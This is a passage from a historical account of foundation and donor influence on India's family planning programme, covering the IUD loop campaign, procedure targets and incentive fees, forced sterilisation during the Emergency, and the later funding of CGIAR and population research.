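The Population Council also had a stake in the survey results. Nobody had reliable birth rates for many of these countries, so the Council used the survey answers to persuade governments that their citizens were asking for a service. Merchant judges that real demand was probably higher than the Council had expected, but almost certainly lower than the surveys suggested. Some demand certainly existed, since Notestein and Taeuber had found it in Japan. The surveys could not measure how much there was, or establish whether a woman who wanted no more children would accept the method on offer.

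### Ford's grants and the Delhi office

B. L. Raina, a former army doctor, ran India's family planning office. By 1959 he had overseen the opening of more than 600 clinics, but births were not falling measurably. He was impatient with the slow work at Khanna and wanted to try publicity in the villages and learn as he went.

The Population Council offered Raina $60,000 for a health education project in 1959. He wanted film projectors, radios and vans, while the Council wanted American consultants on site and a careful experimental design. Notestein, by then the Council's president, told him that it could not just supply equipment. Raina would not accept consultants who might take control. The Council supported similar research in the United States instead, giving Donald Bogue's centre at the University of Chicago about $103,000 between 1961 and 1963 and another $160,000 between 1964 and 1966.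 Bogue tested ways of persuading poor families in Chicago and the rural South to use birth control, and described these communities as a laboratory for poor countries.

Meanwhile Raina had found a more agreeable donor in the Ford Foundation. Ensminger had been urging its head office since 1951 to fund family planning directly, and the trustees became more willing after Henry Ford II left the chairmanship in 1956. Raina wrote to Ensminger in July 1959, and the foundation approved $330,000 within two months and a further $603,000 in 1961. The Council had little leverage over Raina because he could turn to Ford, even though Ford was also the Council's main backer.

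The grants were by far the largest outside aid that the family planning programme had received. They were to pay for two communication specialists in Raina's office, six research units in universities and institutes, fellowships in the United States, training for village workers and a research fund. One unit was at the Demographic Training and Research Center in Bombay, which the Council had helped create in the 1950s with Ford money. Ensminger joined the government committee that oversaw the spending. Dudley Kirk, the Council's head of demography, called the arrangement a "blank check" for Ensminger and the ministry.

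Ensminger had unusual access for a donor's representative. He knew Prime Minister Nehru well, often attended meetings of the Planning Commission and sometimes ghostwrote government reports on programmes that Ford was helping to fund. He proposed to spread contraception the way advisers in the agricultural package programme had spread new seed, through talks, demonstrations and influential villagers. In 1963 the government began to shift from clinics to "family planning extension", a term borrowed from agriculture, in which workers went out to find people instead of waiting for them to come. Ford's influence is plain here, although Raina had asked for this help and shared Ensminger's enthusiasm for quick results.

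The Council also came to accept his way of working. In 1962 it put Bernard Berelson, the former head of Ford's behavioural sciences programme, in charge of communication research. That year Berelson told a conference of population researchers that he had been spending his time with agricultural advisers and advertising people, and cared less about sampling methods than about flipcharts. He became the Council's vice-president in 1963.

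The money itself had less effect than the sums suggest. The communication programme used little of the 1961 grant, and in 1966 Ford moved all but $55,414 of it to other population projects. In August 1967 Ensminger reviewed the whole effort in a memorandum to himself, which he titled a "self-examination" of Ford's involvement in family planning in India.

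## Family planning in India, 1965 to 1977: the IUD, targets and forced sterilisation

### Why funders wanted a device

The Population Council wanted a contraceptive that did not depend on the user's continued motivation, and the intrauterine device (IUD) came close. A doctor places this small loop or ring in the womb, where it can prevent pregnancy for years, and the woman usually needs medical help to have it removed. Women on the new pill, by contrast, had to remember to take it every day. Sreenivas (2021), in *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India*, quotes two Indian family planning consultants who thought it "hazardous to entrust the pill to our women".

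Ernst Gräfenberg, a Berlin gynaecologist, fitted silver intrauterine rings in the 1920s, but reports of infection turned the profession against them. Encouraging articles from Israel and Japan revived some interest in 1959. That year the Population Council made its first grants for IUD research, to Lazar Margulies and Jack Lippes. According to the University at Buffalo's *Lippes Loop Intrauterine Device*, Lippes worked independently while mainstream medicine condemned such devices. India later chose his S-shaped plastic loop. The IUD is the clearest example in the Indian programme of donor money changing research, because Western gynaecologists had largely abandoned the subject.

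### What doctors knew by 1962

In the spring of 1962 the Council called a conference on the device in New York, and Tietze and Lewit, in *Intra-Uterine Contraceptive Devices*, published its proceedings. Tietze, a physician and statistician, reviewed forty years of results. He measured failure as pregnancies per 100 woman-years of use:

$$\text{failure rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{pregnancies}}{\text{woman-years of use}}$$

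In an American series published in 1948, 266 women used a coil for a total of 468 years and four became pregnant, a rate of 0.9 per 100 years of use. None had a serious complication, but almost two-fifths reported some uterine disturbance and a fifth gave the method up. A New Zealand gynaecologist who tried the ring on 140 women had much worse results. Over an average of ten months, the women had nine pregnancies, two severe haemorrhages, two severe inflammations and two perforated wombs.

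Gräfenberg had examined every patient to exclude pelvic infection, which a ring can make worse. He also insisted on strict cleanliness and some gynaecological experience. By 1962, then, the conference had good reason to think that the device worked well when a careful doctor chose the patients and followed them up, and that a fair number of women would still want it removed.

Much of the discussion was about relaxing those conditions. Alan Guttmacher, the New York obstetrician who chaired the meeting, had just toured India and South-East Asia and wanted "birth control for a nation". When a gynaecologist from Bombay said that accurate histories of pelvic infection were hard to get in India, Guttmacher suggested fewer restrictions on insertion in poor countries. Another American doctor, Robert Willson, went further and said that "perhaps the individual patient is expendable in the general scheme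 of things". But Don Jessen, who had fitted the device in 121 poor patients in Chicago, would not recommend it for such women without close medical supervision. Guttmacher had opened by promising to be frank if the evidence showed a hazard, and the proceedings, which India's planners could have read, do print the bad results beside the good ones.

### The launch and the collapse

Sushila Nayar, India's health minister from 1962, had been Gandhi's physician and had shared his doubts about contraceptives. A trial of the loop changed her mind. Time's *India the Loop Way* reported in 1965 that only eleven of 2,839 women had become pregnant, five of them after the loop was no longer in place. Nayar told journalists that the loop was "foolproof". The trial was good evidence that the loop prevented pregnancy over a short period, but little evidence of what would happen when hurried staff fitted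 millions of women and never saw them again.

A loop cost about a cent to make, and the Council gave India a million or more. *Contraceptive for Indian Women* (*The Press*, 1965) reports a plan for two million insertions in 1966–67 and five million a year after that. Together with sterilisation and other methods, these were meant to cut the birth rate from 40 to 25 per 1,000 people within ten years.

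The loop spread quickly at first. Almost no Indian woman had one before March 1965, and staff inserted 800,000 in the planning year 1965–66. But the Council's loops arrived unsterilised, with one inserter for every twenty, so nurses and doctors had to clean the loops and inserters between patients, often in a tent or a van. Peace Corps volunteers in Bihar saw workers wipe the inserter on their saris instead. The volunteers told Ford Foundation consultants, who advised them to stay focused on the targets. This account comes from the historian Matthew Connelly's summary of his own research, *How did the 'population control' movement go so terribly wrong?* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2008). He also cites a 1971 government study in the state of Maharashtra, in which almost 58 per cent of women had pain after insertion and 43 per cent had severe or excessive bleeding. Three-quarters of their husbands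 had been happy with the decision at first, but more than half of those changed their minds.

Insertions fell steeply from 1967. By July 1968 the total had reached about 2.5 million in more than three years, half of what the planners had hoped for in a single year. Officials blamed rumours that the loop caused cancer, and accused village midwives of spreading them to protect their income from abortions. Some rumours were false, but seeing a neighbour bleed for weeks was enough to put a woman off. Some women who asked to have the loop removed were refused, and went to a private doctor or a midwife, or had a relative pull it out.

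The Council was slow to respond to such trouble. The India Forum reports that the Council's researchers would reconsider a device only if other test countries also reported the blood loss that Indian women complained of. Even sympathetic researchers judged the device by a low standard. The demographers Kumudini Dandekar and Surekha Nigam studied 2,100 loop users in rural Maharashtra to find out why insertions had fallen, and concluded that most women "bore the device patiently".

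### How targets and fees worked

The government wanted a lower birth rate, but it could not hold district officers to that goal because birth rates take years to fall and India counted births badly. Officials could count procedures every week, so they turned the goal into a target for IUD insertions. The norm was 20 insertions per 1,000 people in towns and 10 per 1,000 in the countryside. A rural district of 1.5 million people therefore had to find 15,000 women, and its officers divided that number among their staff.

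From October 1966 the health ministry paid the states eleven rupees for each IUD insertion, about $1.50 at the time, so a district that met a quota of 15,000 would bring in 165,000 rupees. The states could split the money between the woman, the staff who inserted the IUD, and the "motivator" who had brought her in. Anybody could be a motivator, including a husband, a landlord or a woman who had just been fitted. Madras state had already set its own sterilisation payments of thirty rupees for the patient and ten for the recruiter.

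All of these people were paid on the day of the procedure. A doctor who turned away a woman with an infection lost a fee, and no one was paid to visit a patient a month later. The scheme therefore discouraged the screening and follow-up that Gräfenberg had thought essential.

It also distorted the reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff fit 100 women with a loop, 30 lose it or have it removed within a year, and 10 of those have another fitted. The reports show 110 insertions, but only 80 women are wearing a loop. Sterilisation figures could also mislead. One study of vasectomies (male sterilisations) in Uttar Pradesh found that staff had systematically falsified the men's ages and that almost half the men were over 50. Many of their wives would have been past childbearing, so those operations prevented few births, though each counted in full towards the target.

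Consent was weakest among the poorest people. In December 1970 S. S. Krishnakumar, the chief official of Ernakulam district in Kerala, held a festive vasectomy camp with free transport, gifts and cash, and reported more than 15,000 operations in a month. His second camp, in July 1971, reported over 63,000. Other states copied him. Such camps paid between 70 and 150 rupees, and most of the men were labourers who earned under 100 rupees a month. The number of operations rose when crops failed and fell sharply when a budget shortfall ended the payments in the mid-1970s. Some of these men surely wanted no more children and were glad of the money. But if demand for an irreversible operation rises and falls with hunger, a signed form isn't good evidence of a free choice.

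There was also plain force before 1975. On the tea estates of Assam, three girls under thirteen had miscarried, and a doctor made their husbands choose between the police station and "inducing" their wives to accept a loop. In January 1969 more than 400 villagers attacked a health centre in Karnal district, Haryana. The Indian Express gave no reason for the attack, but it quoted an official who denied that anyone was sterilising people by force.

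### Who pressed for what

The Population Council focused on the IUD known as the loop, which it promoted eagerly. At a second conference, Bernard Berelson predicted that the loop would "change the history of the world". Harry Levin, a Council consultant, suggested rewarding women who accepted it with ballpoint pens and small plastic gadgets.

Ford worked on delivery. It ran a pilot project in the Hooghly district of West Bengal that became the model for the national campaign, paid for a factory so that India could make its own loops, and kept consultants close to the ministry. One of those consultants found that Ensminger's farming model had limits, writing that it was "considerably easier to demonstrate the benefits of fertilizer than of vasectomy". Ford's advisers also recommended payments, as did advisers from the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Planned Parenthood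 Federation, a network of family planning associations.

USAID, the United States government's aid agency, replaced Ford as the programme's largest foreign donor in 1966. A U.S. State Department *Editorial Note* records that in April 1967 nineteen senators backed spending $50 million a year on "voluntary family planning programs" abroad. Two years later USAID's annual family planning budget had reached that sum, twenty times its level three years earlier, and its administrator complained that he could not possibly spend it.

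It is less clear how far Johnson used food aid to force population control on India. Connelly writes that in 1965 a study by the economist Stephen Enke convinced Johnson to withhold food. Enke had calculated that paying poor people to accept sterilisation or an IUD did 250 times more for economic development than other aid. According to The New York Review of Books, Johnson himself declared that five dollars spent on population control was worth a hundred spent on development. A draft White House message in the LBJ Library (2025) would have made aid depend on how vigorously countries helped themselves, and it listed population control after farming, education and health.

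But the conditions he pressed on India, as in Komer's memo, were mostly about farming. A second U.S. State Department *Editorial Note* summarises Johnson's telephone calls about Indian food aid in November 1966. He complained about fertiliser, investment, grain prices and Indira Gandhi's foreign policy, and the note has nothing on birth rates. It covers only a few calls, so it doesn't rule out pressure over birth rates at other times.

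Connelly adds that India now agreed to pay people who accepted IUDs or sterilisation. This makes the payments look like a condition of receiving the grain, but the dates don't quite support that. Madras was paying for sterilisations before the central government did, and an Indian committee recommended targets and bonuses for medical staff in 1965. Time's report on the launch that year described a subsidy of a dollar per insertion, to be split between midwives, doctors and local agencies. American pressure probably made the payments larger and harder to refuse. Nayar called dependence on reluctant givers "humiliating" and argued that Indians had a duty to have fewer children so that the country could do without their aid.

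In 1966, on the recommendation of United Nations advisers, the government relieved its family planning directorate of responsibility for the health and nutrition of mothers and children, so that field staff could concentrate on birth control. The World Bank's president, Robert McNamara, said in 1969 that the Bank would not pay for health care unless it was strictly related to population control, because health services cut the death rate. The Association for Asian Studies' *India, the Emergency, and the Politics of Mass Sterilization* reports that the Bank lent India $66 million between 1972 and 1980.

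Foreign funds never exceeded 10 per cent of India's total health budget. Their share of family planning spending must have been higher, since family planning was only one part of that budget. Still, India depended far less on its donors than a small institute depends on a single foundation.

### Davis in 1967, Bucharest in 1974

Kingsley Davis, who in the 1940s had argued alongside Notestein that modernisation lowers birth rates, thought the donors were paying for the wrong thing. In *Population Policy*, published in Science in November 1967, he welcomed the end of the long opposition to action on population but expected the programmes to fail. Family planning, he argued, helps couples to have the number of children they want. If they want four and all four survive, a programme that works perfectly will still double the population every generation. Governments would have to change how many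 children people wanted, for instance through later marriage and better work for women outside the home.

Davis also complained that hardly anyone would fund studies of population policy other than family planning, and he considered this "blocking of alternative thinking and experimentation" itself an obstacle. A reader's letter in *Obstacles to Population Control* (Jaffe, Sweezy and Davis, 1968) replied that he had understated the problem. Neither Davis nor the letter writer was neutral, but the earlier neglect of Taeuber's ideas on women's education supports their claim. Davis could hardly claim persecution, since he had a chair at Berkeley and ten pages in *Science*, but donors could tolerate a famous critic without funding the research he wanted.

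They did sometimes look beyond voluntary contraception, but towards involuntary methods. A 1967 Ford report discussed a speculative contraceptive mist that a single aeroplane could spray over India once a year, with an antidote available on prescription. Berelson favoured research into an involuntary but reversible method, though he doubted that it would prove feasible. Davis's argument could support either social reform or compulsion. Someone convinced that poor people wanted too many children could conclude that girls needed schools, or that the state should limit births without consent.

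In India, the sharpest early criticism came from *Towards Equality* (1974), a report on the status of women that the government had commissioned. The committee that wrote it, which included prominent women academics, questioned why the state put population control ahead of the health of mothers and children, and refused to make birth control a major part of its inquiry. Sreenivas regards the report as a forerunner of later feminist criticism, but it did not change the programme's priorities.

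From August 19 to 30, 1974, 135 countries met in Bucharest for the United Nations' World Population Conference, where they debated mainly how population was related to development. *Bombast in Bucharest*, a hostile report by the American radical magazine Science for the People, explains why the donors were on the defensive. Birth rates had fallen in a few places such as Taiwan and South Korea, but family planning had made almost no difference in most of rural Asia, Africa and Latin America. Even studies from the Population Council now supported the view that birth rates fall as part of wider social change. The conference's best-known slogan, that development is the best contraceptive, is usually credited to Karan Singh, India's health minister.

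John D. Rockefeller 3rd, who had founded the Council, made a similar argument in his own speech, calling for "new and urgent attention to the role of women" in development. The Population Reference Bureau's *John D. Rockefeller 3rd, Statesman and Founder of the Population Council* says that many people who had spent their careers on contraceptives and clinics took this as a professional and personal rejection. Taeuber's old argument received attention once Rockefeller, who had funded the field, took it up, but his change of mind had no visible effect on India's programme, which by then belonged to the Indian government.

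### The Emergency

In June 1975 a court found Indira Gandhi guilty of malpractice in the 1971 election, and the opposition called for her to resign. She declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents without charge and censored the press. Her younger son Sanjay, who held no government office, made family planning and slum clearance two of his personal causes.

In April 1976 Karan Singh announced a National Population Policy. It raised targets and payments, froze the states' seats in parliament at the 1971 census so that fast-growing states would not gain seats, and allowed states to pass laws for compulsory sterilisation. Singh had become known for putting development first, but less than two years after the Bucharest conference he had decided that India could not wait for it. Maharashtra passed a bill to sterilise couples with three or more children, but the Emergency ended before the central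 government approved it. Most of the force that people remember came through administrative orders.

Chief ministers competed to please Sanjay Gandhi and passed quotas down to police, tax collectors and teachers. Uttar Pradesh withheld teachers' pay until they were sterilised or found others who would be. In one Delhi neighbourhood, the anthropologist Emma Tarlo found that people needed a sterilisation certificate to get a plot of land after the authorities demolished their homes, or to get hospital treatment, rations, and water or electricity connections. Officials could meet the requirement with somebody else's certificate, so middlemen bought and sold them. People with money or rank passed the demand on to others, and the burden fell on those with neither.

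*Data on Sterilization* (Ministry of Home Affairs, India, 2025) reproduces the figures that a later commission of inquiry collected. A selection shows how much the states differed.

| State or territory | Operations 1975–76 | Target 1976–77 | Operations 1976–77 | Operations ÷ target, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 4.8 |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 4.3 |
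| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 3.7 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 2.1 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 165,163 | 400,000 | 741,713 | 1.9 |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 | 1.1 |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.9 |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 1.9 |

Delhi and the northern states far exceeded the central government's sterilisation targets. Madhya Pradesh missed its target in the first year, then performed nine times as many operations in the second. Kerala, the home of the voluntary mass camp, fell short of its target. About three-quarters of the operations in 1976–77 were vasectomies, but surgeons also sterilised some two million women.

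Officials had reason to inflate these totals because their pay depended on them. The number of deaths is probably too low. The commission, under the retired chief justice J. C. Shah, received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation, roughly two for every 10,000 operations in the peak year, and 548 complaints that the authorities had sterilised unmarried people. Both figures omit families who were afraid to come forward or never heard of the inquiry, as well as people the police shot. The journalist Kuldip Nayar reported in 1977 that police had killed thirteen people in a village in Sultanpur district and twenty-five at Muzaffarnagar, both in Uttar Pradesh, when crowds resisted.

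Open criticism was dangerous but still possible. In the spring of 1976 the Economic and Political Weekly, a Bombay journal, printed "Will Forcible Sterilization Be Effective?" by the public health scholar D. Banerji.

Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost her own seat. Congress's share of the vote fell from 43.9 per cent in 1971 to 34.5 per cent. By Connelly's count, the party lost 141 of the 142 seats in the states where sterilisations had risen most. He is partly right to regard the result as a popular verdict on population control. But the same northern states had also seen many of the arrests and demolitions, and sterilisation numbers alone don't predict the vote. Andhra Pradesh reported nearly twice its target, yet Congress won 41 of its 42 seats. Voters seem to have objected more to the coercion than to the policy, and they returned Gandhi to power three years later.

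### Whose programme was it?

Connelly puts most emphasis on an international movement of experts and donors who answered to nobody in the countries where they worked. His best evidence is that they kept supporting India's programme in 1976, when the coercion was already known. A Swedish aid official admitted that stories of young unmarried men being dragged to the operating camps were true in far too many cases. McNamara visited Delhi and wrote that India was moving "at long last" to address its population problem. The World Bank, Sweden and the International Planned Parenthood Federation all increased their funding.

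That shows the donors were complicit, but not that they were in control. American leverage had shrunk since Washington cut off aid over the Bangladesh war in 1971, and Ford had long since stopped being the main donor. Sreenivas objects that histories of population control tend to treat Europe and the United States as the drivers even when they include India. In her account, the Indian women's movement of the 1950s supplied many of the first family planning workers. Indian voluntary associations ran loop camps in the 1960s, and the Family Planning Association of India kept working with the state during the Emergency. Before 1975, readers wrote to Indian newspapers to complain that the government was doing too little.

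Rebecca Williams's *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), based on the Shah Commission's archive, argues that the government wanted sterilisation as a technical fix for poverty, and that people remember the "excesses" but have forgotten that purpose. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package*, which draws on the historian Gyan Prakash, points out that both the programme and its coercion began before the Emergency. The commission assumed that family planning had been voluntary until 1975, so it never examined the effects of the targets and fees over the previous ten years. This account suited both the new government, which wanted to keep the programme, and the donors.

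The foundations' role is documented mainly in their own files. The Rockefeller Archive Center used the papers of Rockefeller, Ford, the Council and Rockefeller 3rd to trace the women-centred approach that governments adopted at the 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo back to the disputes around Bucharest. It describes the change as contested. These papers are better evidence of how donors changed their minds than of what happened in loop camps in Bihar.

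Responsibility differs across the programme. India would probably not have fitted 800,000 loops in a year without the Council, which knew the conditions for using them safely. Indians and foreigners both devised the targets and fees, and foreign consultants helped to make them standard. Indian officials decided to use the police, and the worst abuses happened in states whose leaders were trying to impress Sanjay Gandhi. The foundations had helped to build a programme that judged its staff by the number of procedures, but they had no say in how an authoritarian government would use it.

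Some defenders of family planning think that Connelly undervalues its achievements. *A New Lens on a Familiar Question* (Seligman, 2008) discusses his claim that organised programmes explain less than 5 per cent of fertility levels in developing countries. In his own article, Connelly allows that they may account for about a quarter of the worldwide fall in fertility since the 1950s. Both figures can be right, because the first concerns differences between countries and the second concerns change over time. Neither is an estimate for India's camps, where many of the men were over 50. After the election, sterilisations fell from more than eight million to under one million a year, and women made up over 80 per cent of the patients.

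## After the money moved on: which institutions and ideas lasted, 1971 to the 2020s

### Two foundations look for partners

By 1967 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations had set up four international crop research centres: IRRI for rice in the Philippines, CIMMYT for maize and wheat in Mexico, and CIAT in Colombia and IITA in Nigeria for tropical farming. Ford had the larger endowment, and Rockefeller had the crop scientists. In 1971 the four centres' core budgets totalled $10 million and were due to reach $16 million by 1975. Each foundation was giving $3 million a year.

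The Rockefeller charities had long meant to hand their projects over. Robert Calkins, a former head of the General Education Board, said in 1951 that "the aim of those who help should be to make their help unnecessary" (quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center). In this case, though, the foundations handed over mainly because they were short of money. Selçuk Özgediz, who worked at CGIAR for 27 years, describes them in its official history (CGIAR, 2018) as "going public" with their investment, like owners selling shares in a firm that has outgrown them.

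From 1969 the foundations met aid officials at Rockefeller's conference centre in Bellagio, Italy. Robert McNamara of the World Bank proposed a consortium, and the head of USAID offered to provide up to a quarter of the consortium's funds. In May 1971 seventeen donors agreed to join the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, now called CGIAR.

### Who decided in CGIAR

For almost forty years CGIAR had no legal status and made decisions by consensus. Each donor chose which centres to support, and each centre had its own board. The World Bank provided the chairman and secretariat, and a Technical Advisory Committee of scientists, half of them from developing countries, recommended priorities. McCalla (2014), in *CGIAR Reform*, admires this design because aid agencies paid for long-term research but their officials could not choose the topics or hire the scientists. He chaired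 the advisory committee from 1988 to 1994, so the design gave him a good deal of influence.

The committee had influence because the Bank acted as a "balancing donor", filling the gaps that others left. For example, the committee might approve $10 million each for centres A and B, and other donors might give A $9 million and B $6 million. A Bank with $5 million to spend would then give A $1 million and B $4 million, so both centres could do the approved work. In the 1990s the Bank began to match other donors' gifts in proportion instead. With the same figures, it would give A $3 million and B $2 million, leaving A with $12 million and B with $8 million. The work most popular with donors now received the most money, whatever the scientists had recommended.

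The founding foundations' share of CGIAR's funding fell quickly. Over the 1970s Rockefeller gave $22.8 million and Ford $21.6 million, together about a tenth of what the ten largest donors gave, and neither has been among the top ten in any later decade. By 1997 only three of CGIAR's fifty donors were foundations, according to Anderson and Dalrymple's *The World Bank, the Grant Program, and the CGIAR*.

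The founders' people stayed much longer than their money, so the accounts don't show most of the foundations' influence in these years. Harrar sat on the first advisory committee with M. S. Swaminathan and David Hopper, Ford's former economist in New Delhi. Ralph Cummings, who had run Rockefeller's Indian programme, chaired the committee from 1977 to 1982, and Hopper chaired CGIAR itself from 1987 to 1990.

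### More donors, but similar research at first

In the 1960s, when the two foundations paid for most of the centres' work, the concentration index must have been close to 0.5. The funding shares in Beintema and Echeverría's *Evolution of CGIAR Funding* imply an index of about 0.1 in the 1980s, equivalent to nine or ten equal donors, and between 0.06 and 0.08 in the 2010s, equivalent to between 13 and 18. If having many donors protects unusual ideas, as Rob Reich's pluralism argument suggests, we would expect CGIAR to have supported a wider range of research than the foundations did.

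At first, the new donors narrowed the centres' research. McCalla says the foundations had planned two kinds of centre. IRRI and CIMMYT would raise yields of the main grains, while IITA and CIAT would study the complex mix of crops, animals and fallow land on which poor tropical farmers depended. The new donors had joined because of dwarf wheat and rice, and they wanted more of the same. IITA gave up its work on managing cleared tropical soils, CIAT gave up its computer models of farms with both crops and livestock, and both became mainly crop-breeding centres.

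The donors had some grounds for impatience. According to the Archive Center, a review of IITA about ten years after its founding praised the institute but found that its research on whole farming systems had been slow to produce results. However, the Mexican wheat programme had taken almost twenty years to release its dwarf varieties.

By the late 1980s donors' interests had shifted again, and new money was going to forests and the environment. CGIAR's own funding was flat, so Hopper, its chairman, proposed bringing in ten existing institutes, hoping to attract some of that money. Five joined in the early 1990s, bringing the number of centres to eighteen. European donors insisted on a separate forestry centre and promised extra money for it, but it never arrived. The research agenda broadened, but the original thirteen centres lost income in real terms for several years. For 1992 all the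 centres together needed $332 million, and donors pledged $251 million.

The donors then asked McCalla's committee how to restructure the network. Its draft offered three options: stop supporting three centres and scale back two more, merge the eighteen into ten, or build ten new bodies out of their parts. The next chairman, Ismail Serageldin, feared that talk of closures would ruin his fundraising and persuaded the donors not to consider the plan. The committee shredded all but three copies. Serageldin raised $20 million from the Bank as matching money, and the immediate crisis passed. McCalla, whose plan had lost, thinks CGIAR repeatedly chose to look for money rather than live within its means. CGIAR ran on consensus, so any determined group of donors could block a closure, which protected bad centres as well as good ones.

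### From core money to projects

Meanwhile donors were attaching more conditions to their grants. Weltagrarbericht's *Changes in the Organization and Institutions of AKST* reports that restricted money, which a centre must spend on a stated purpose, rose from 36 per cent of CGIAR's funding in 1992 to 57 per cent in 2001. Beintema and Echeverría found that projects of under three years had become common. A breeder may need ten years to produce a variety, so a programme may have to win three or four grants in a row from donors whose priorities have probably changed.

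CGIAR tried to reverse this in 2010 with a common fund to pool donors' money and pay for joint programmes. Donors wanted to keep choosing particular centres, so the designers added a third "window" that passed money straight to the centres. Between 2011 and 2019 only 27 per cent of funding went through the pooled windows. Total funding peaked at more than $1 billion in 2014 and fell by 29 per cent after inflation over the next five years, while the pooled part fell by more than half. Rural 21's *Moving towards One CGIAR* (2021) describes almost constant reorganisation since 2000, which ended in a plan to run the centres as a single organisation.

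Foundation money became important to CGIAR again after the Gates Foundation began giving in 2004. In the 2010s the foundation provided 10 per cent of CGIAR's money, second only to the United States with 17 per cent, while the shares of the World Bank, Canada and Japan fell. Government donors also have their own priorities. Horn-Muller (2026), in *Inside the 'America First' makeover of a global hunger program*, reports that the Trump administration is remaking USAID's Feed the Future laboratories, a separate agricultural research programme that was meant to benefit the world.

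### Population research after the foundations

In 1968 Ford's population officers still thought that any foundation concerned with people's welfare should make lowering birth rates abroad a high priority. But government aid soon far exceeded the foundation's budget, and its staff lost faith in large technical assistance programmes. During the 1970s Ford's work in South Asia moved away from ministries and universities towards women's groups and village organisations. Rockefeller started a Population Sciences programme in 1982, mainly for research on fertility and contraceptives.

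Most of the American demography centres that Ford had supported survived, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, had begun paying for population research in the late 1960s. The centres also belonged to universities, which could pay professors out of tuition fees. But the NIH was interested mainly in American health, and more of the centres' work came to deal with families and ageing in the United States.

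In India the government took over the population institutes. The Bombay training centre became the International Institute for Population Sciences, which trains demographers and runs the National Family Health Survey, begun in 1992. A Ford-supported institute for health administration merged with the government's family planning institute in Delhi in 1977. These bodies kept their staff and gained permanent budgets, but they now depended on the ministry whose programme they were supposed to study.

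### Demeny's complaint

In 1988 the demographer Paul Demeny argued in "Social Science and Population Policy" that money had narrowed population research. Since the 1960s, he thought, the main funders had treated family planning services as the answer to population growth. Researchers who depended on those funders therefore studied how to deliver the services, and had little chance to ask whether the programmes worked at all or whether another policy would work better. He accused what he called the population industry of using its money to enforce "predictability, control, and subservience". He thought developing countries lost most from this, and Indian demographers later quoted him on it.

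Kingsley Davis had said something similar in 1967, but Demeny worked for the Population Council and edited its journal, *Population and Development Review*, where the article appeared. His freedom to publish it there slightly weakens the charge of subservience, at least for senior people in New York. A young researcher in Dhaka or Lucknow whose salary came from a contract to evaluate clinics was in a much weaker position. Demeny relied on his knowledge of the field rather than a count of rejected proposals, so his article is better evidence of which questions had few funders than of how many good studies funders turned down.

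Defenders of applied work could answer that a government running thousands of clinics needs to know which methods women abandon, and why. They could also cite the World Fertility Survey, which interviewed women in more than forty developing countries between 1972 and 1984, largely with money from USAID and the United Nations. In 1987 John Cleland and Christopher Wilson used such data to argue that economic change explained falling birth rates poorly, and that the spread of new ideas and knowledge about birth control explained them better. This was serious theory built on data the population industry had paid for, and other scholars used the same data to argue against it.

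Their conclusion did suit the funders. But Demeny's complaint was about which research people could get paid to do, and the surveys are only a partial answer to it. They let scholars test theories of why births fall, but couldn't show a government what a different policy would have achieved. By 1992 his colleague Geoffrey McNicoll was complaining that funders had lost interest in population and turned first to child health and then to rainforests.

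### Donors pay for the critics

Feminists had objected for years that population programmes treated women as a means of reducing births. In the 1980s some of them created international organisations, partly with the foundations' help. Joan Dunlop, who had advised John D. Rockefeller 3rd on his 1974 Bucharest speech, led the International Women's Health Coalition. Her colleague Adrienne Germain had written a report on women's roles for the Ford Foundation, also in 1974.

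Ford changed its official policy around 1990. It hired José Barzelatto, a former World Health Organization official, to run its population programme, and he brought in Margaret Hempel. Their 1991 strategy centred on reproductive health, meaning a woman's health and choices throughout her reproductive life, with contraception as one part. Ford began paying for social research on sexuality, work on AIDS, and projects such as counselling for adolescent boys in Kenya. Barzelatto and Hempel thought Ford could take on subjects too sensitive for other donors.

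The next United Nations population conference took place in Cairo in September 1994. Ford's officers had met in Rio de Janeiro in April 1993 to plan for it. They knew that governments would settle much of the final document beforehand, in meetings that had usually excluded voluntary organisations, so they paid for women's networks to attend the regional preparations. The sociologist Perrin Elkind calculated that Ford spent $5.5 million on grants connected with the conference, Rockefeller $1.8 million and MacArthur, a Chicago foundation, $1.5 million. Ford and MacArthur coordinated their work, but Rockefeller's aims sometimes conflicted with theirs. At Cairo, 179 governments approved a programme that supported women's control over their own fertility, broad access to health care and an end to violence against women.

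Ford's staff were delighted, and reported to their trustees that the change "mirrors the 1990 reorientation" of their own programme. The Rockefeller Archive Center agrees that the resemblance was not a coincidence, but it relies heavily on Ford's files, and Ford's officers had good reason to claim success. Ford's South Asian grants had been moving in this direction since the 1970s, and in 1986 Indian feminists took the government to court over trials of an injectable contraceptive. The Clinton administration also supported much of the women's agenda. Ford probably did more to get the critics into the negotiations than to create the criticism. Without Ford's money, government delegations and population experts would have dominated the Cairo conference as they had earlier ones.

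It is still an awkward example of pluralism, because one foundation supplied over 60 per cent of the three foundations' Cairo money and its own officers had come to share the dissent it paid for. Demeny's question about which other policies might work got no comparable backing.

The money didn't last either. According to the Guttmacher Institute, an American research organisation, donors' interest peaked around each population conference and governments often cut their funding afterwards. Frey (2011) reports that world spending on family planning services fell from more than $600 million a year in the late 1990s to $340 million in 2007. By then AIDS programmes were competing for the same health budgets.

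### India drops its national targets

India kept its national targets for sterilisations and other contraceptives after the Emergency. In 1994, some months before the Cairo conference, a government committee under Swaminathan, the wheat geneticist, recommended dropping targets for particular methods. The health ministry tried this in 1995 in Tamil Nadu, Kerala and selected districts elsewhere, and abolished the targets nationally in April 1996. The World Bank had recommended the same change, and lent money for the broader reproductive and child health programme that followed in 1997.

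The Cairo conference gave Indian reformers an international standard to hold their government to, and the World Bank offered money. But the first states to try dropping targets already had low birth rates and good health services, so targets no longer seemed necessary there and were easier to give up. Elsewhere, many district officers kept using targets under names such as "expected levels of achievement". In November 2014 more than a dozen women died after sterilisation camps in Bilaspur, Chhattisgarh, where one surgeon had operated on 83 women in a few hours. The national government had changed its policy but had not replaced the camps, the payments or the habit of counting operations.

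### A second Green Revolution, for Africa

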